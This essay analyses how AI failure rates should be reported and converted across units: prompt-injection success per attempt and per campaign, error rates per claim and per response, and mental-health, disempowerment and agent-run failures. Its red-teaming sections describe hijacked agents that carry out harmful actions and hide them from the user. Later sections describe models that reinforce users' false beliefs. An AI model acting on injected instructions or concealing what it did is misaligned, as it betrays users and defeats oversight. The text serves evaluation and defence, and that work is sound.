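The denominator in the first browser test is easy to misread. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each web environment, and 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. These rates exclude attempts where the agent never opened the poisoned page, since it was not exposed to the attack. The chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts could be many times higher.

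Results also lose their labels when others report them. VentureBeat gave 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as the attack success rates against Opus 4.5 in coding environments. In Anthropic's coding test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, the rates against the same model with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts) were 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200.

Even two tests with the same name may not be comparable. With Shade in coding environments, Opus 4.8 has a rate of 7.03% per attempt, over 20 times that of the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may be weaker, but the attacker may also have been much better, since Anthropic explains that it had already practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. The $p$ in the formula depends on both the model and the attacker.

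### The same rate, one scenario or thirteen

For each Shade test, the Opus 5 system card reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table adds the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt would have succeeded if all scenarios had been equally vulnerable. The figures are for Opus 5 with extended thinking and without safeguards.

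| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Expected if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Coding and computer use have practically identical success rates per attempt. In computer use, where the agent clicks and types on a screen, the rate of 0.54% comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All 15 were in one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. The 2,600 attempts on the other 13 scenarios all failed, so no scenario had the average rate of 0.54%. A developer needs to address one scenario for computer use but thirteen for coding.

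Safeguards can lower the success rate of a single attempt without lowering the rate over repeated attempts. In the computer-use test of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, they cut the single-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%. Within 200 attempts, Anthropic recorded a success rate of 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them. These percentages fit 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the increase is a single scenario and may well be chance, but there is no sign that the safeguards helped against an attacker with 200 attempts. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate on a graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

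### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public red-teaming competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models for prize money. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no hint of it in its final reply. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats and 8,648 successful attacks, a pooled rate of 3.2%.

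Submissions were another possible denominator. Participants could chat with a model as often as they liked and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 67,634 submissions, of which 12.8% succeeded. The published rates use chats as the denominator, which measures effort better but counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure.

The 3.2% is of little use to an attacker or a defender. An attacker has one target, running one model, and wants to know the chance of getting in before giving up or getting caught. Rates for single models ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an average across models doesn't describe that target. A defender wants to know which of the agent's tasks are open to attack. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Opus 4.5 therefore had a rate of only 0.5%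 even though participants found a way in for more than a third of the scenarios.

The pooled rate also depends on how participants divided their time, since they could switch freely between models and scenarios. A few skilled people account for a disproportionate share of the successes, and a group of beginners would have lowered the rate without making any model safer. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments. They call their results an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability because participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. That is reasonable as far as information goes, but an average over participants of all abilities is not an upper bound on what the best of them can do.

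For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. This count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so its expected value would grow in proportion to attempts even if a single scenario produced all the successes. The straight line is therefore not evidence that attempts are all alike or that persistence never runs into diminishing returns. Diminishing returns would show up in the number of different scenarios breached.

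The organisers also reran a selection of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of these worked again on the same model. For Opus 4.5, the chance of success per attempt was about 0.5% while participants were searching and perhaps a hundred times higher once they had found a successful attack, so a formula with a single $p$ cannot describe both stages.

The failure rate also depends on how the failure event is defined. When Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its final reply also met the conditions set for it only 23.7% of the time. A company that cares about the action itself, hidden or not, would have to start from a rate of about 2% instead of 0.5%.

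### Per attempt or per campaign

An *attack campaign* is all the attempts that one attacker makes at one goal. Its success rate is $P_k$, where $k$ is the number of attempts the attacker can make.

Failure rates should be reported by campaign because real attackers can often try again, and a breach does the same harm whether the first or the fifteenth attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that Opus 5's benchmark rates carried over to a company that faces 100 independent campaigns a year, each of 15 attempts. At 2.0% per campaign, the company should expect two breached targets, with an 87% chance of at least one. Multiplying the 1,500 attempts by the per-attempt rate of 0.2% gives three expected successes, more than the number of breached targets, because some campaigns would succeed more than once.

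But a campaign figure means little without the number of attempts, $k$, and the choice of $k$ can be arbitrary. With enough attempts, most models approach 100% and the figure no longer distinguishes between them. The figure is also coarse, since in a test with 14 scenarios, one lucky success moves it by seven percentage points but hardly changes the rate per attempt.

Per-attempt reporting also suits attacks in which nobody gets a second try. Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 different agents each read such a page once, the expected number of hijacked agents is 10,000 times the success rate of that particular attack. (The average over all attacks in a benchmark would be the wrong number to use, since most of them are much worse or much better than the one on the page.)

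Detection gives defenders another reason to want the rate per attempt. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts in the real world raise the chance that someone notices. Let $d$ be the probability that a failed attempt gives the attacker away and ends the campaign. If the attacker would otherwise carry on for ever, the campaign succeeds with probability

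$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}$$

An attacker who has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt and is never detected will eventually succeed. If the defender catches 1% of failed attempts, and one detection ends the campaign, the campaign succeeds 33% of the time. At a 10% detection rate, it succeeds about 5% of the time. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the risk as much as a much more robust model can, but a table of success rates at 200 undetected attempts does not show this effect.

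Evaluators could avoid the choice by publishing the number of successes in each scenario. If a scenario had $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that $k$ of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Averaging this over scenarios gives an estimate of $P_k$ for any $k$ up to $n$, without assuming a particular mixture. For Opus 5 in the computer-use test, the estimate is 3.9% for 10 attempts and 7.1% for 200. Using the average rate alone would have given 5.2% and 66%.

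The estimate assumes that the order of the attempts does not matter. If the attacker learned as it went, its first ten attempts were weaker than ten chosen at random, and the evaluator would also have to publish which attempt was the first to succeed in each scenario.

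## From messages to conversations, users and years

Ordinary use gives a chatbot many chances to fail, even though most users aren't trying to make it fail. An answer contains several factual claims, a conversation contains several answers, and a user may come back every week for a year. To convert a failure rate from a smaller unit to a larger one, a reader needs to know how the failures are distributed, because ten wrong claims may be spread across ten answers or all appear in one. Developers often publish the rate without the distribution.

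### Claims and responses

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published two error rates for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled: the share of claims that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. In the table, gpt-5-thinking succeeds o3, and gpt-5-main succeeds GPT-4o. The last column is a calculation that assumes errors are independent.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Responses with any incorrect claim, if independent |
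|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 66% |

For example, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response, so it made about 7.5 claims in all, and $1-(1-0.045)^{7.5}$ is 29%.

The published response rates are all less than a third of the calculated ones. Part of the gap must come from counting only responses with major errors as failures. The rest would come from errors clustering in the same responses. For example, a response that confuses two people with the same name will probably get both the birthplace and the career wrong. The published figures don't show how much each contributes.

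The size of the improvement also depends on the unit. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had 65% fewer incorrect claims but 78% fewer responses with a major error. If errors were independent, the reduction per response would have been 58%, smaller than the reduction per claim. Either major errors fell faster than minor ones, or the remaining errors were more clustered in the same responses.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. According to the news site Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2 gives GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% per claim and 7.3% per response. Compared with the launch figures, the rate per claim is down by three quarters and the rate per response is up by half. The prompts, the grading or the version of the model under that name may have changed, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the model got better or worse.

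GPT-5.2 Thinking had errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses, so reading 0.8% as the chance that a response contains an error understates that chance by a factor of about seven. The share of responses with an error can't exceed the average number of errors per response, so these responses must have contained at least seven claims on average.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August supplement to that model's system card, again covers both units and reports "factual error rates" roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. The prompts came from areas where models often get facts wrong, and OpenAI warns that the values do not reflect everyday use.

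A 60% reduction in the error rate per claim does not always mean a 60% reduction in the share of responses with an error. If every response had 20 independent claims and the error rate per claim fell from 5% to 2%, the share of responses with an error would fall from 64% to 33%, a reduction of 48%. The two reductions are about equal only when errors are so rare that a response hardly ever has more than one.

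### Conversations

Once a model has agreed that the government is following a user, it is more likely to agree again, because its earlier agreement is now part of the text it is continuing. Failures therefore cluster in some conversations.

Suppose every conversation has 20 responses. Each response has a 0.1% chance of failing until one fails, and after that each later response has a 50% chance of failing. Then 2.0% of conversations contain a failure. The failure rate per response is 0.57%, nearly six times the initial 0.1%, because most failures follow an earlier one. Someone who knew only the 0.57% and assumed that responses fail independently would predict that 10.8% of conversations contain a failure, more than five times the true share.

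Some failures appear only over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a user's harmful intent, although the whole conversation can make it clear. An evaluator who graded each response in isolation might pass all of them. The resulting failure rate per response cannot be converted into a rate per conversation, because the two rates measure different events.

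OpenAI also tests its models in long mental-health conversations with a simulated user who reacts to what the model writes. Graders check every response, but the published score is the share of all responses that comply with policy. On self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%. If each conversation had ten responses, the share of conversations with at least one violation could be as low as 9.9%, with every response in those conversations a violation, or as high as 99%, with violations spread as thinly as possible. Independence would give 65%. (OpenAI chose difficult cases, so none of these figures apply to ordinary traffic.)

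### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured a failure rate for whole conversations. They checked 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs or that the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

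For this kind of failure, the conversation is a better unit than the response. Helping a user write one romantic message is ordinary writing assistance, but in one group of conversations Claude wrote such messages for users to send over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait. The researchers also found that most patterns of reality distortion escalated during the conversation, often because users built on each confirmation they received.

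Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048%. The search for these signs also covered conversations rated moderate, which are more common, so dividing the second figure by the first does not give the share of severe cases that did harm. The researchers consider 0.048% a likely lower bound, since a user who later regrets following Claude's advice may not return to say so.

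The 95% confidence interval around the 0.048%, from 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error. The filter missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this measure would count a moderate conversation that the model rated as severe as agreement. If 1% of all conversations were moderate and the model rated one in 20 of them as severe, this alone would add 0.05 percentage points to the severe rate.

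The researchers apply their rate to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and get 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. The estimate holds only for a chatbot with a similar mix of topics. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming. If the models behave alike, the Claude rate is probably too low for a general chatbot.

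The number of people these 76,000 conversations would involve is unknown. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analysed each transcript on its own, so they could not tell whether two conversations came from the same user.

### Messages and weekly users at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the share of weekly users and the share of messages with possible signs of three problems.

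| Problem | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |

To compare the two columns, one needs the number of messages per user. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, which is 25.7 messages each. (Dividing by the 800 million weekly users of October would give about 22, but this combines the messages of one month with the users of another.)

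If every message had the same independent 0.01% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, the share of users with at least one such message in a week would be

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{25.7}\approx 0.26\%$$

The reported share is 0.07%, so the messages must be concentrated among fewer people. The average number of flagged messages per flagged user is

$$\frac{0.0001\times 25.7}{0.0007}\approx 3.7$$

For emotional attachment, independence predicts 0.77% of users instead of 0.15%, and the average is about five flagged messages per flagged user.

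The 3.7 is much less certain than it looks because it is calculated from rounded percentages. The published 0.01% could have been between 0.005% and 0.015% before rounding, and when the rounding of the 0.07% is included, the average could be between 1.7 and 5.9. The figure for attachment is more precise, between 4.1 and 6.2, because rounding has a smaller relative effect on 0.03%. Even the lowest of these values are above the average we would expect if messages were flagged independently, which is barely more than one per flagged user.

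Differences in how much people use ChatGPT can hardly explain the gap. If 1% of users sent half of all messages, independence would still predict 0.25%, because even a heavy user's chance of sending a flagged message would be small enough to grow almost in proportion to the number of messages. The figures show that some people are much more likely than others to send such messages, or that one such message tends to lead to another.

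OpenAI warns of false alarms. When a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The message rate for psychosis and mania is also one in 10,000. The user rate limits how many of the flags can be random mistakes. Random mistakes would be scattered over many users, so if one flagged message is enough to flag a user, they can account for at most about a quarter of the flagged messages. Any more would push the share of flagged users above 0.07%. This limit does not apply to mistakes concentrated in a few accounts, such as that of a novelist writing about a character with psychosis.

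For suicide, the same division would give 8.6 messages per user, but this number has no clear meaning because someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts adds to the message count without adding to the user count. The figures do put the share of users with any explicit or implicit sign between 0.15% and about 1.3%. The lower limit assumes that signs of planning also count as signs of ideation, and the upper limit would be reached only if every flagged message came from a different person.

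### A million users and "extremely rare"

OpenAI describes the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare". One message in 10,000 fits this description. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied the user percentages by 800 million weekly users and reported 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond with a chatbot, and 1.2 million whose conversations indicated plans to harm themselves.

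Both are correct, but "extremely rare" describes a proportion of conversations, for which OpenAI gave no percentage, while the headlines give a count of people. A reader who hears "extremely rare" would not guess that one user in 670 shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. About a tenth of the world's adults use ChatGPT, so a small percentage of them comes to about 1.2 million people, and that count would grow with ChatGPT's popularity even if the percentage stayed the same.

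Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* reports both people and messages, with 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages for psychosis and mania, so readers can calculate that there are about three messages per person. But it also adds the three groups of users together to get "nearly three million people", although OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one problem. The true total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and three million, if they do not overlap at all.

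### From a week to a year

A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. Suppose that ChatGPT has the same 800 million users every week and that 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania each week. If the same people are affected every week, the yearly share is also 0.07%. If different people are affected every week, it is 52 times as high, or 3.6%. If every user has an independent 0.07% chance each week, the yearly share is practically the same, since $1-(1-0.0007)^{52}$ is also about 3.6%.

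Everything in between depends on one unknown number. Let $w$ be the average number of weeks in the year in which an affected person shows signs. Then

$$\text{yearly share}=\frac{52\times 0.07\%}{w}$$

| Weeks with signs per affected person | Share of users in a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| 10 | 0.36% | 2.9 million |
| 4 | 0.91% | 7.3 million |
| 1 | 3.6% | 29 million |

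How messages cluster within a week does not indicate how long a user's problem will last. Someone who sends four alarming messages on a Tuesday may be in a crisis that ends by Friday or may have a chronic illness.

OpenAI could settle the question by counting the accounts that its classifier flagged at least once in 52 weeks. It could get a partial answer sooner by measuring what share of this week's flagged users were also flagged last week, a month ago and six months ago. The classifier would have to stay the same throughout, which may be difficult because OpenAI expects to refine its definitions and warns that future measurements may not be comparable. The real user base also changes, and one model update can affect all users in the same week.

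False alarms add up over a year, just as a judge's mistakes do over repeated samples. Suppose 0.06% of users have a lasting condition and show signs of it every week, while the classifier wrongly flags a different 0.01% each week. In any week, six out of seven flagged users are true cases. Over a year, the true cases are still 0.06% of users, but the false alarms reach 0.52%, so about 90% of the people ever flagged were flagged by mistake.

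A yearly count of users would also overstate the number of people by more than a weekly count does. Chatterji and colleagues note that one person may have several accounts, and that ChatGPT counts logged-out users by their browser cookies. Someone who clears those cookies every month could appear as twelve users in a yearly count, but as only one in most weekly counts.

Comparisons with national health statistics need the same care. Platformer cites a figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure, and the equivalent for a year could be anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%. It also covers only people who write to ChatGPT about suicidal planning or intent, which is narrower than having serious thoughts of suicide.

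### Users in distress and failures of the model

All these percentages describe what users wrote. A user with signs of psychosis is not a failure of the model, which may have answered perfectly. The number of failures is

$$\text{failures}=\text{messages}\times P(\text{distress})\times P(\text{bad response}\mid\text{distress})$$

plus any bad responses to messages that nobody recognised as signs of distress. OpenAI published the probability of distress in October 2025, but for the probability of a bad response it gave only relative reductions and scores on deliberately difficult tests.

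| Area | Reduction in ChatGPT traffic | Reduction on the difficult automated test | Reduction according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The middle column is calculated from the published scores. For psychosis and mania, compliance with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so non-compliance fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the earlier GPT-5, which may explain some of the difference.

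The amount of harm left after a 65% reduction depends on the original rate of inadequate responses. If 40% of responses to people with signs of psychosis or mania used to be inadequate, 14% still are, but if it used to be 1%, it is now 0.35%. At 1.8 million such messages a week, that would mean 252,000 inadequate responses in the first case and 6,300 in the second. The remaining 8% cannot be used as the missing rate, because it comes from the deliberately difficult test.

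The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so an absolute failure rate of a few percent would depend heavily on who did the rating.

OpenAI also wrote that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in difficult long conversations. If this means that 95% of conversations finish without a failure, one in 20 contains at least one. If it means that 95% of responses are reliable, a conversation with 20 responses would have a 64% chance of at least one failure, assuming failures are independent.

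Emotional reliance does not fit neatly on either side of this division. OpenAI counts signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT among the characteristics of its users, but the model's warmth and flattery may have helped produce that attachment, even if every response was acceptable when judged alone. To measure how much the model contributes, researchers would have to follow similar users with different models over weeks or months, because graders cannot measure it from single responses.

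In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI used replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast that the share of responses violating its mental health policy would fall from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02%, or 200,000 per billion, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecast applies to the model before any additional safeguards.

Dividing this 0.02% by the prevalence figures from October 2025 would not reliably show how often the model fails a person in distress. The 0.02% is twice the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, so either the policy must cover much more than these two conditions or the graders must be counting differently. The two sets of figures are also nine months apart and concern different models.

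OpenAI's 0.02% is an average over the last responses of conversations, because OpenAI sampled all conversations with equal probability and regenerated only the last response of each. A conversation with 42 responses therefore has the same weight as one with two. Suppose that 90% of conversations have two responses, with a failure rate of 0.01% per response, and the other 10% have 42, with a failure rate of 0.1%. The average over last responses would be 0.019%, but the average over all responses would be 0.073%, since 70% of responses come from the long conversations. If long conversations are riskier, as the escalation in the Claude data suggests, multiplying OpenAI's rate by the total number of responses would underestimate the number of failures.

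## From single steps to whole agent runs

An agent run consists of many steps, and in some tasks one bad step is enough to ruin the result. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$ and all $n$ steps have to go right, the run succeeds with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

A run's chance of success is the chance that none of its steps fails. At an error rate of 1% per step, a run of 69 steps has an even chance of success, and a run of 500 steps has a 0.7% chance.

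In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun turned this into an argument against language models, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If every token has some fixed chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

The same formula allows a more hopeful reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

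$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of a step, but it raises the number of steps at which a run still has a 50% chance of being error-free from 69 to 693. For this calculation, Sinha and colleagues explicitly assume, following LeCun, that every step has the same error rate regardless of the other steps and that the model never corrects a mistake.

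### Equal, independent and final errors

Differences in error rate between the steps of one run have little effect on its chance of success. If ten steps in a run of 100 each have a 10% error rate and the other 90 have none, the run succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 37% if every step has a 1% error rate. Differences between tasks have a larger effect. If the error rate per step is 0.2% on half of all tasks and 1.8% on the other half, the average is still 1%, but 49% of 100-step runs succeed. Repeated attempts at a mixture of prompts produce fewer failures than the average rate predicts for the same reason.

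Steps can also depend on one another without breaking the formula, as long as $e$ is the right error rate. Let $h_i$ be the *hazard rate* at step $i$, meaning the chance that this step goes wrong if all earlier steps went right. The chance of a run without errors is then exactly

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

however the steps are related. But the error rate that evaluators can most easily measure, the share of all steps that contain an error, also covers steps that come after a mistake, and those may be much worse. If they are, putting this average into LeCun's formula makes error-free runs look rarer than they are, as it did with the responses in a conversation.

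The weakest assumption is that mistakes are final. A coding agent that breaks a program can run the tests, see what failed and fix it. If it fixes 90% of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step is effectively 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues measured how the error rate changes during a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models tested were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average hazard rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

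A model could do worse in later turns because the conversation is longer or because its own mistakes are now in it. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting value, though very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. The more wrong answers they put into the history, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the very large models. They call this effect self-conditioning.

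Self-conditioning cannot lower the share of runs without any mistakes, because it starts only after a mistake. It raises the average error rate across all steps and lowers whatever chance an agent has of finishing well after an early mistake.

Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a history full of wrong answers as after a correct history. Reasoning also let models do far more additions within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed after a few additions when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, reached 2,176 additions with a success rate of at least 80%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per addition.

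This result counts against LeCun's argument. R1 writes many more tokens than V3 to reach its total, so if every token had the same chance of a fatal error, R1 should have done worse. Evidently, most of the wrong tokens in a chain of reasoning do no lasting damage. But adding up numbers is very different from running a company's servers, where an agent has many possible actions and cannot undo all of them.

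### A half-life for agents

Real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so the best-known data on long runs measure a task's length by how long it takes a human professional. The data come from METR, a research non-profit that tests agents on a suite of software tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% time horizon $T_{50}$ is the half-life:

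$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord compared the first ratio with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the data are.

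The minutes in this model measure human working time, not the agent's running time. METR (2026) explains that a time horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, and that the agent may take far more or far less time over the same task. It is therefore a mistake to multiply Ord's hazard rate by the hours an agent has been running.

Human professionals did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would have left them with a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20%. A year later Ord decided that agents did not fit it either. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits this to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

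$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^\kappa}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the overall scale and $\kappa$ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when $\kappa=1$, falls when $\kappa<1$, and rises when $\kappa>1$. Every model in Hamilton's analysis had a $\kappa$ below 1. Ord puts the typical value for agents at about 0.6 and the value for humans at about 0.37.

The table shows how much depends on $\kappa$ for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

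| | Constant hazard ($\kappa=1$) | Falling hazard ($\kappa=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Longest task with 90% success | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The two curves meet at ten hours only because the agent has the same 50% horizon under both. Their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17, and a company would need to know the 99% horizon before it left an agent unsupervised. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right. Even the 80% horizon depends on the modelling. In a note from March, METR (2026) suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, and finds it hard to rule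 out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

### What a success curve cannot show

If the hazard falls during a run, an agent that has survived the first hours would be fairly unlikely to fail in the rest. But the curves in this dispute don't directly show how the hazard changes within a run, because METR's data contain no task at more than one length, and the curves therefore compare one-hour tasks with different tasks that take ten hours.

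Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of its tasks, and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour it fails on 27.5% of all its tasks. By the start of the sixth hour it has failed on nearly all the hard tasks, and the hazard rate (the chance of failing in that hour on a task it hasn't yet failed) is 6.7%. The hazard rate seems to have fallen by three quarters, although it is constant on each task. Ord warned of this in a footnote to his original paper.

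Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that little can be inferred from the curve about how risk changes during a task. In a model where tasks differ in difficulty but share the same pattern of risk over time, a Weibull curve with $\kappa=0.6$ is compatible with any within-task $\kappa$ of 0.6 or more, including a constant hazard and a steeply rising one. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied widely in difficulty, the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53. More data of the same kind would not help, because even a perfectly measured curve has the same ambiguity.

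Variation in task difficulty also affects the horizons. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) says that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. Moss estimates that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude as a result.

A human minute may not be a sensible unit of exposure either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems. Difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, whereas a constant risk per human minute would make a 30-minute task far riskier than a 2-minute one. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases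 are tenfold.

### When every run has to succeed

A company that gives an agent the same job every night needs it to succeed every time. The usual measure for this is *pass^k*, the chance that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. If $q$ is the probability of success on a given task, then

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}\left[q^k\right]$$

where the average is over tasks. This is one minus the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts, so Jensen's inequality applies again, and pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate to the power of $k$.

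Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass^8, the probability of succeeding on all eight runs of the same task, averaged across tasks. Suppose both agents average 50%, but one always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, while the other succeeds half the time on every task. Pass^8 is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second. Readers can't see this difference if a benchmark report gives only the average.

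METR's agents are closer to the first kind. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by AI system and task, and found that the results were unanimous (all successes or all failures) in 83% of the groups. We would expect about 60% if the runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the system and how long the task takes a human.

Part of the explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's more detailed model gives each task its own difficulty, but it still needs an extra correlation between runs, because some systems are unusually good or bad at particular tasks. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than running a new one. This is mostly reassuring for the company with the nightly job, because an agent that has succeeded several times will probably succeed again, provided that the job is the same each night. An agent that has failed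 several times is unlikely to do better on the next attempt.

Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that measures the same thing in human time. The task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon for one run. It would be four times shorter if the hazard were constant and there were no differences between tasks.

### Two short runs and one long one

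Repeated runs can also help with the question that a success curve leaves open. Two runs of a one-hour task take an agent through two hours of risk, as much as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard is constant on every task, succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be exactly as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the hazard falls, the two short runs have the lower chance, because the agent goes through the dangerous first hour twice. If it rises, they have the higher chance, because the agent never gets to the more dangerous second hour. Zhao's general formula is

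$$\text{pass}^2(t)=S\left(2^{1/\kappa}\,t\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is now the shape within a task.

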